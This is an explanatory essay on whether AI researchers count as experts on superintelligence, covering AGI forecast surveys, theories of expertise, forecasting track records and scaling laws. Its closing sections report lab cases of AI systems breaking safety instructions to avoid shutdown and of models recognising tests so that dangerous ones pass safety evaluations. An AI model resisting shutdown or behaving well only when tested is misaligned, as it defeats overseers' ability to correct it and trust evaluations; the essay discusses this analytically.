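# Are there experts on superintelligence, and how much should AI researchers' forecasts of AGI and its risks count?

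## What is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. AI researchers disagree about when either will arrive and whether superintelligence would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People on every side cite experts, but it is an open question whether anyone is an expert on these matters.

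Definitions of AGI vary and can be vague, so two researchers who forecast different years for its arrival may have different machines in mind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" only for a system with roughly median human intelligence. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses an economic definition in its founding charter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, objects that the charter leaves it unclear which tasks count and how many of them are enough. Surveys of researchers often use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for machines that match or beat an ordinary worker in most occupations.

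Careful forecasters give probabilities instead of a single date, such as a 10% chance of AGI by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. A forecaster is well calibrated when her probabilities match how often the events happen, so about three in ten of the events she gives a 30% chance occur. Checking this requires a long run of forecasts with known outcomes, which weather forecasters have. Nobody has such a record for the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once, and nobody could ever compile one for human extinction.

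The debate involves two claims about expertise. The first is that nobody is yet an expert on superintelligence, because there has never been one to study. The second is that AI researchers still know more than most people about when AGI will come, because they know what present systems can do and which problems remain. A person can hold both, because the first is mostly about what a superintelligent machine would do, and researchers could make a good guess about when AGI will come without knowing that.

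The first claim has supporters among people alarmed about AI as well as among sceptics. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind today's leading AI systems), became alarmed in 2023. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he concedes that humanity has no experience of machines more intellectually capable than itself. He writes that AI researchers normally settle questions by running experiments, but here they have to reason more like social scientists.

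### Two lists of researchers

Early in 2015 Bill Gates joined Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in voicing concern about superintelligence. A writer for the magazine Popular Science answered all three in *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He had questioned Bengio, Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, and the two founders of a startup called Vicarious. He concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence, now or in the future, and asked why anyone should listen to Gates instead. He insisted that he had picked these researchers for their work on machine learning, not their published opinions. Even if so, he was treating four people from three organisations as representative of a whole discipline. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, in the magazine's March issue, Bengio said that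 people in his field were worried about the fear-mongering instead.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied there in May 2015 with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He complained that the press kept quoting the same few sceptics and drew up a counter-list. To qualify, a researcher had to be a full professor with highly cited papers or a respected scientist in industry, and had to have made several strong statements about a near-term "singularity" (runaway machine progress), extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. He found ten contemporaries who qualified, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; Marcus Hutter; Jürgen Schmidhuber; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. He added two dead founders of the field, Alan Turing and I.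 J. Good.

Alexander's list refutes the claim that no serious researcher was worried. It is weaker evidence of how worried they were, because it counts researchers who expected superhuman AI soon along with those who expected a catastrophe. Russell wrote about species-ending problems, but the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to overtake people by 2050 and welcomed it. Andrew Davison, who works on robot vision, thought superhuman AI might be 20 or 30 years away and mostly declined to say whether that was good or bad.

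Alexander doubted that there was much of a controversy. As he read them, the sceptics held that human-level AI was far off and that banning AI research would be foolish, and the leaders of the AI-risk movement agreed on both points. Even LeCun had said that people should think about the risk and design precautions. On Alexander's reading, the two sides disagreed about when to start preparing, and the underlying question was whether progress near the human level might be so sudden that nobody could prepare later.

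In the comments under the essay, one reader suspected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, much as optimists about life on Mars may be more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that critics could not dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would rule out trusting anyone. Another reader, a sceptic, accepted that result and wrote that both groups might be untrustworthy for different reasons. He also made the first of the two claims, arguing that nobody can be an expert in an area that lacks a definition.

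### One question to 193 Fellows

Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to replace lists with data. He was arguing against the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had done much to spread the worry. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Etzioni gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

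Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose "in the next 10 years". Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. The respondents were eminent. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, names Geoffrey Hinton, Ed Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig among them.

In September Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review, under a headline that said the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. To reach that conclusion, he added the last two groups together and described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported the combined figure as 92% of experts. Etzioni also printed comments from respondents, one of whom called Bostrom a professional scaremonger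 and compared him to Donald Trump.

The inference depends on a further premise, that a danger more than 25 years away is no danger. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in the same magazine by Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, objected that by this reasoning people should also ignore climate change. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as fairly have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about threats. Russell had himself taken part in the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", and was therefore counted among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom's views would have fitted the same answer, since his book expressly does not argue that a breakthrough is near, and he thought the researchers' typical forecasts put too little weight on late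 dates.

Dafoe and Russell also objected to Etzioni's charge that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They compared it to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity. They added that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

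To show that experts were worried, they cited an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. More than half of the top-cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or catastrophic outcome, but Walsh reports that there were only 29 such respondents. "Inevitable" is also too strong a description of the answer "more than 25 years".

The figures were hardly in dispute. Dafoe and Russell also published a longer comparison of the two surveys and found the results similar, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. Walsh agrees, provided Etzioni's question is read as asking for the date by which the event is 90% likely, but he thinks the question is too ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions. For example, a Fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a Fellow who saw a 1% chance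 could both reasonably tick "more than 25 years", so Etzioni's format hid a difference that matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to worry.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for printing the Trump comparison and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He maintained that claims about AI risk need data and that his article had supplied some. His only reply to the main objection, that the date when superintelligence arrives doesn't show how dangerous it would be, was that the two sides differed on many details and that time would tell.

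### The appeal to authority changes sides

Luke Muehlhauser was worried about AI himself and ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence. His December 2014 article for the World Economic Forum, *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, was one of the more careful treatments of expert opinion in this period. He opened with a survey of top-cited AI scientists, then cautioned readers not to rely on it too heavily. He wrote that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems such as search engines and self-driving cars, but not at long-term forecasting, and that their record at predicting progress in AI is mixed at best.

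Muehlhauser looked for a better way to forecast HLMI and did not find one. A review of more than 1,000 technology forecasts suggested that quantitative trends tend to beat expert judgement. But the trends that had held up best were in computing hardware, and HLMI also depends on breakthroughs in algorithms, which trend lines don't capture. He concluded that people should distrust confident claims that HLMI is near or that it is far away. He treated its effects as a separate question. His case for concern did not depend on HLMI arriving soon, and he expected it later than most AI scientists did.

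Most people in public debate cited experts more freely, and in 2023 the worried side gained many more experts to cite. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported in the New York Times that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with them, did not.

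The organisers emphasised these credentials. They headed their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) "Top AI Scientists Warn", and they labelled each signatory of the *Statement on AI Risk* an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure". They listed Gates as an "Other Notable Figure". The "AI Scientists" included Bengio, whom Popular Science had quoted against Gates in 2015, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another sceptic the press often quoted that year. Hinton, Norvig and Russell, who had all answered Etzioni's survey, also signed.

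The sceptics kept citing experts too. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter saying that AI is not an existential threat to humanity. BCS described the more than 1,300 signatories as "technologists and thinkers", but the BBC called them experts in its headline, *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*. Late in 2025 Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* contrasted the AI companies' predictions with a study in which most experts doubted that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the decade.

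By the autumn of 2026 the roles of 2015 had more or less reversed, with AI researchers warning of extinction and a journalist urging calm. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within two days, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine AI experts who feared extinction. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Franzen (2026) disagreed with Coxon and with Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a higher estimate, about 50%, in an essay for TIME. Its title, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), comes close to the claim that there are no experts to ask.

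### Four questions under one label

The phrase "expert on AI risk" combines at least four questions: what is technically possible, when it will come, what its effects will be, and what should be done. These are easily confused, as Etzioni's survey shows. A Fellow who ticked "never" may have been giving an opinion about what is possible, while the other three boxes concerned timing. The article's headline was about effects, and its practical message, that people should stop worrying, was advice about what to do.

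Bengio has tried to pull the questions apart. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he asks readers to put a probability on each of four statements, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A holds, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
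- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Suppose two people both put A at 80% and B and C at 50% each. If one trusts existing defences and puts D at 90%, her estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 6%. If the other puts D at 20%, his estimate is 48%. Their estimates differ by a factor of eight even though they agree about the technology and its timing.

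Knowledge of machine learning helps most with A, which covers both possibility and timing, and it also helps with C. It helps much less with B, which is about human malice, or with D, which depends on police forces, armies, hospitals and computer security. Bengio likewise says that answering the poll takes a background in several fields besides AI. Whom to survey is therefore also in dispute. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that one large survey of AI researchers had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

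The four probabilities are not enough to decide what to do. Etzioni and Muehlhauser both thought human-level AI was probably a long way off, but drew opposite conclusions. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Etzioni later proposed watching for warning signs, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. That works if the signs leave enough time to respond. Muehlhauser thought the necessary research and coordination would take several decades, in which case waiting for the signs means starting too late. They disagree about how long preparation takes, and a survey about arrival dates cannot resolve that.

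Opinion has also moved furthest on this last question. In 2015 Alexander reported that both believers and sceptics thought it foolish to ban AI research. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Their answers depend partly on what they know about the systems and partly on how much danger they think the benefits are worth. Machine-learning researchers have no more authority than anyone else on the second point.

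## What makes someone an expert, and when can experts predict?

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines expertise using both a comparison and a threshold. According to Goldman (2001), *Experts*, an expert has more true beliefs about a subject, and fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people, and also knows a substantial number of truths about it. Goldman admits that this threshold is vague. If nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject, someone who merely avoids a few of the common errors knows more than nearly everyone but is still not an expert. The claim that AI researchers know more than most people about when AGI will come is a comparison, while those who say that nobody is an expert on superintelligence have in mind a standard that they think no one has reached.

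The comparison with other people is easy to pass when they know very little. *What do experts know* gives the example of students who have taken a college chemistry course. They know more chemistry than most people, who never studied it at that level, but few of them are experts. Requiring an expert to be in the top 0.01% would exclude the students, but it does not help when a whole profession is ignorant. In 1348, the king of France asked the Paris medical faculty to explain the plague. The professors probably knew as much about disease as anyone in the country, but they blamed a conjunction of Saturn, Jupiter and Mars.

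Goldman also requires an expert to be able to use what she knows to answer new questions in her field. He distinguishes the main questions of a subject from questions about the evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who knows all the evidence and arguments but is largely wrong on the main questions is an expert only in a weak sense. A person could therefore become an expert on superintelligence in this weak sense by reading everything written about it, and still be quite mistaken about what a superintelligent machine would do.

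### Doing the work and talking about it

Goldman's definition is hard to apply because anyone counting an expert's true beliefs must already know which beliefs are true. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans look instead at what people have done and whom they have worked with. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), they describe three levels of expertise, drawn from their own field. A sociologist who starts studying a group of physicists has no expertise in physics. In time he may gain interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the physicists and analyse their work. He will rarely gain contributory expertise, which is enough to add something to the physics.

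Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, director of the American detector project LIGO, about whether the team understood noise well enough to build instruments four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to nearly the required level and that the extra length would close the remaining gap. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the instrument, which the large detectors would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, though he thought it would be the boring kind that engineers can fix.

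Collins later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in an imitation game, in which judges try to tell a real specialist from a pretender by their answers to questions. The game tested only part of what a physicist can do. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain that the rules banned mathematical questions and that the organisers edited out giveaways of style. They still hold that someone can learn from talk alone to make technical judgements as well as a practitioner, though they present the boldest version of this claim as a conjecture that may be wrong. Collins also tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself and ended up disagreeing with the physicists. He and Evans call that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

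If Collins and Evans are right, a philosopher or journalist who has never trained a neural network could become a good judge of claims about machine learning after enough years among people who train them. Reading popular books is not enough. Collins and Evans warn that a clear account of a science makes readers feel they understand it when they don't. They also suggest that the specialists' way of talking would decay if nobody were doing the work, since Collins could learn to talk about gravitational-wave detectors only because other people built them.

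In this theory, experience matters more than formal qualifications. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Local sheep farmers knew a great deal about how their animals grazed and how rainwater moved on the hills, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers had contributory expertise which in some respects exceeded the scientists'. They also criticise scientists who speak outside their own specialism, because these scientists know other fields through simplified accounts and are often more certain of a result than the specialists who produced it. By this standard, Stephen Hawking's expertise in physics gave his warnings about superintelligence no special authority.

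This helps us decide whom to consult, but is less useful for judging whether their predictions will come true. An astrologer may have decades of practice and a technical language that outsiders cannot imitate, and Collins and Evans concede that they have little to say about why astrology does not count as expertise. Psychologists have had more success with this problem because they compare people's judgements with what happened.

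### When experience produces good judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had opposite experiences of expert judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it, with good results. Kahneman, as a young man in the Israeli army, had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless as predictions, but he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

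Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, and reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. They agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, using signs that in several cases had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A trader who picks individual stocks does not meet the first condition, because if public information reliably showed that a share was cheap, its price would already have risen.

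A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. Poker players often lose good bets, but skill shows over many hands. Feedback can also do harm if it misleads. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches seemed correct.

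The psychologist James Shanteau had already compared whole professions. In the abstract of his paper, Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different ones. Those who found experts poor had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who found them impressive had looked at fields such as physics. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reproduces Shanteau's two lists, from which these are examples:

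| Experts do well | Experts do badly |
|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Clinical psychologists |
| Livestock judges | Personnel selectors |
| Astronomers | Parole officers |
| Chess masters | Intelligence analysts |
| Insurance analysts | Stockbrokers |

Feedback explains much of the difference. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and she makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year. A parole officer may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner reoffends, and he never learns how the prisoners he kept inside would have behaved. Shanteau also thought that experts do better when what they judge doesn't change. Weather forecasters do well even though the weather changes, which suggests that good feedback can make up for a changing subject.

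However, a single grade for each profession is too crude. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, and Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for people to be skilled at some tasks in their job and unskilled at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but bad at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Both tasks draw on the same knowledge of the company, so neither the analyst nor her clients can easily see where her skill ends. Her confidence is a poor guide, because good and bad intuitions feel much the same.

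A brilliant person is still a novice at a task if she has never had feedback that would let her learn from her errors. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat intelligence as pure reasoning ability, distinct from knowledge gained through experience and training.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but people can also predict by calculation. Astronomers can date a solar eclipse centuries ahead because their theory of how the moon and planets move has passed many tests. A well-tested theory can therefore make up for a lack of direct experience, at least when the new case resembles those the theory was tested on.

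### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known test of expert prediction is the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected forecasts from 1984 to 2003. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he reports gathering 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. The experts included government officials, professors and journalists, with views ranging from Marxist to libertarian.

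Each question in Tetlock's study had three possible outcomes. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether a government would lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. Experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings were supposed to add up to 10. Tetlock could then compare their accuracy with that of someone who knew nothing and gave every outcome the same chance. The experts were often only slightly more accurate. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock later said his major finding was that political experts were seriously overconfident.

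How good the experts in Tetlock's study look depends largely on the comparison group. The specialists clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they did hardly any better than experts from other fields who kept up with the news. Once forecasters had some knowledge of politics, which helped a good deal, a career spent studying one region added very little. Kahneman and Klein write that the experts were no better at long-range political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, objects to the common summary that experts are useless, arguing that the experts were bad but other people were worse.

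Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends will continue, did better than the experts. The same happens in many other fields. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professional judgement with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think this is mainly because a formula treats the same evidence the same way every time, which matters most when the evidence is weak. But building a reliable formula requires a body of similar past cases.

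Tetlock used an old distinction between foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. According to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book, the open-minded and self-critical foxes consistently forecast better than the hedgehogs, who were more doctrinaire and predicted too much change. Choosing experts by their prominence may therefore favor worse forecasters, since a person with one big idea is easier to quote.

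Kahneman and Klein blame poor long-term political forecasts more on the task than on the experts. They ask how different the twentieth century would have been if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and whether anyone could have known. They think long-term political forecasting is impossible, which goes a little further than Tetlock's study can support. The study showed that his experts could not do it well, but somebody else might have found a better method.

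### Superforecasters and their range

Tetlock did find some people who were better at forecasting, on questions about the nearer future. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with five teams and a control group. The tournament had hundreds of questions, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Most were about international politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. They recruited thousands of volunteers, picked out roughly the top 2% after each year and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters kept most of their lead in the following years, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if they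 had just been lucky.

The organisers scored answers with the Brier score, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. For a question with several possible outcomes it is

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and someone who gives 95% to an event that does not happen scores 1.805, close to the worst possible score of 2.

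The tournament asked about hundreds of political events, so its organisers could tell good forecasters from bad even though each event happened only once. This offers an answer to people who think it meaningless to put a probability on a unique event, among whom Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) count John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. Others reply that every event is unique in some way, and that its uniqueness depends on which other events one compares it with. Mellers and colleagues show that better forecasters, better psychological methods and better statistics can all improve forecasts of one-off political events.

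The superforecasters' record covers a fairly narrow range of questions. Most looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Forecasters therefore got little practice at telling a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. Politics may be predictable over six months but unpredictable over twenty years, in which case Tetlock's two projects do not conflict. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later asked superforecasters about human extinction by 2100, a question well outside the range in which they had proved themselves.

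It is also less clear than many people suppose that superforecasters beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, had to be corrected because it credited superforecasters with a result that belonged to the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining many people's forecasts. Averaging removes a good deal of individual error, so a combined forecast can beat an expert even if few of the contributors could do so alone. According to the review, titles such as "top forecaster" are not very reliable either. In another tournament, a team that included one of the review's authors had a relative Brier score four times better than that of the official team of "top forecasters".

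### A checklist, tried on earthquakes

These findings suggest five questions to ask about anyone who claims to predict something:

1. Regularity: do similar cases recur, with signs that reliably go with particular outcomes?
2. Feedback: do the forecasters learn soon and clearly whether they were right?
3. Tested theory: do they have a theory that has survived attempts to refute it on cases like this one?
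4. Track record: has anyone scored their past forecasts of this kind?
5. Agreement: do practitioners who work independently reach the same answer?

Some of these questions matter more than others. Without some regularity, there is nothing to learn from experience. Forecasters can learn a regularity in two ways, from feedback or from tested theory, and a strong theory can make up for scarce feedback, as it does with eclipses. A track record is the best evidence that forecasters have learned something. Agreement is the weakest evidence, since the Paris professors also agreed with one another. Researchers in Klein's tradition often identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues, but they also want evidence that the colleagues' opinion reflects success at the job. Because expertise is fractionated, one has to ask these questions about a particular task rather than a profession.

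Seismologists, who are experts by any of the definitions above, show why. They know where the dangerous faults are and why strain builds along them. They also know that earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, and they can forecast how quickly aftershocks will die away. On these tasks they have regular patterns and plenty of feedback, and their theories have done well.

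Seismologists can explain why a fault must eventually slip, but they can't predict the date of the next large earthquake. Nobody has found a warning sign that reliably comes before large earthquakes and not at other times. A given fault may produce a large earthquake only every century or two, so a seismologist can spend her whole career without learning whether she was right about it.

Earthquake prediction also has a poor track record. Six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck near Parkfield in California between 1857 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In 1985 the US Geological Survey predicted another, with a 95% chance that it would come before 1993. Scientists filled the area with instruments, but the earthquake didn't come until September 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear warning. Chinese officials did order an evacuation before the Haicheng earthquake of February 1975,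 after a series of smaller shocks. But the next year an earthquake destroyed Tangshan without any such warning and killed more than 240,000 people.

Seismologists agree that they cannot predict the dates of earthquakes, so they give probabilities over long periods instead. For example, the US Geological Survey put the chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay area between 2014 and 2043 at 72%. That helps someone write a building code but not plan a holiday. A layperson who wants a date can learn from seismologists only that nobody knows it, which is useful when an amateur claims to.

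Seismologists know much more about what a large earthquake would do to a city than about when one will happen, whereas people claim that AI researchers know more about when AGI will arrive than about what it would do.

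## Is there an established science of superintelligence?

Seismology is an established science even though nobody can date the next large earthquake. Its specialists have thousands of past cases to study and a tested theory, and they settle most of their own disputes. People who say that nobody is an expert on superintelligence usually mean that it has nothing of the kind. They rarely set the argument out in full, but it runs roughly like this:

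1. A subject is an established science only if its specialists can check their claims, either against real cases or with a theory that has passed tests on similar cases, and only if they settle disputes that way.
2. There are no real cases, because no superintelligent machine exists.
3. No tested theory shows how such a machine would behave.
4. No community of specialists settles disputes about superintelligence.
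5. Without an established science there are no experts.
6. Therefore nobody is an expert on superintelligence.

The first premise is the easiest to accept. Astrobiology, the study of possible life beyond Earth, is consistent with it, even though the field has journals and university posts and nobody has found such life. Astrobiologists know about the chemistry that life on Earth needs and the gases a telescope could detect around a distant planet, but none of them is an expert on how aliens behave. Journals and university posts alone don't make a field a science, since medieval universities taught astrology.

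### Is there anything to study?

Whether superintelligence already exists depends on the definition. E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks it has existed for thousands of years, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). He applies the word to collective systems that regulate themselves. Historians and economists study such systems, but those systems are not what worries Bostrom or Bengio.

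The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026) that present AI combines roughly human skill at language and reasoning with a computer's speed and memory, so it can read a whole scientific literature in minutes. It is still worse than people at some things, but a machine could be very powerful without being better at everything. Smith points out that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, yet humans took over the planet.

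Current AI systems still fall short of superintelligence in the usual sense. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes current systems' abilities as "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Researchers can therefore study superhuman ability in a few domains, but they have no machine to study that has it in almost every domain and acts on its own.

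Smith himself goes further, betting that today's AI could take control of the Earth if it had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, good robots and a fully automated supply chain. He admits he may be wrong, and no one has a safe way to test this.

### What researchers can measure

The premise that there is no tested theory was nearly true when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Researchers now have some quantitative regularities, of which scaling laws are the best known. These relate a language model's error in predicting text to its size and the amount of text used in training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

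L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the error, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and D is the number of word fragments in its training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the text became. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion fragments of text. The formula gives an error of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for a model a quarter of its size trained on 1.4 trillion fragments, which takes about as much computing power to train. Hoffmann's team built the smaller model, and it did better than Gopher across a wide range of tests. Two years later, outside researchers redid the fit and found mistakes in the published constants. The team made and tested a surprising prediction, and others checked the work, as happens in an established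 science.

Capability evaluations, which are standard tests of what a model can do, also build on one another. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its *Preliminary Report* (July 2026), cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, or grows about 3.3 to 8 times a year. The panel inferred that if the trend continued, AI agents (systems that pursue a goal with little supervision) would soon take on jobs that occupy programmers for days or weeks. By December, the best agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

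Other researchers run experiments on how models behave. The panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Anyone with access to the same model can repeat such an experiment, change the wording of the instructions and see whether the behaviour persists.

But these results go out of date quickly. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes a randomised trial in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make open-source programmers a little slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment failed because programmers dropped out or switched to other tasks, afraid of having to do their normal work without AI.

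### From present models to much stronger ones

None of these findings is about superintelligence, so their value depends on how far they apply to it. They are most useful for showing that something can happen. For example, a single well-run experiment in which a model resists shutdown refutes the claim that machines never would. Observation has also settled some questions once debated in the abstract. The Planned Obsolescence essay describes past debates over whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human checking each step, all of which people have since done.

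Trends give weaker support than theory does. A scaling law can predict the error of a model ten times larger than any in the sample, and the prediction may well be right. But the error measures how well the model predicts text, and researchers can't tell from a small improvement in it which new abilities will appear or what the model will do with them. Bengio and colleagues write that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. AI researchers mostly lack a theory that explains the trend, as astronomers have for eclipses, so they have little warning of where it will stop holding.

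Evidence of safety carries over worst of all. Suppose that a safe model always passes a certain safety test and a dangerous model passes with probability q. Someone who begins by thinking the two equally likely should, after seeing a pass, believe that the model is safe with probability

P(safe | pass) = 1/(1 + q).

If dangerous models pass only 5% of the time, this comes to 95%, and the test is very informative. If they pass 90% of the time, it comes to 53%, and the tester has learned almost nothing. A dangerous model passes more often if it can recognise a test and behave well during it. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A superintelligent machine would presumably be very good at this, so the tests may be least informative about the most important systems.

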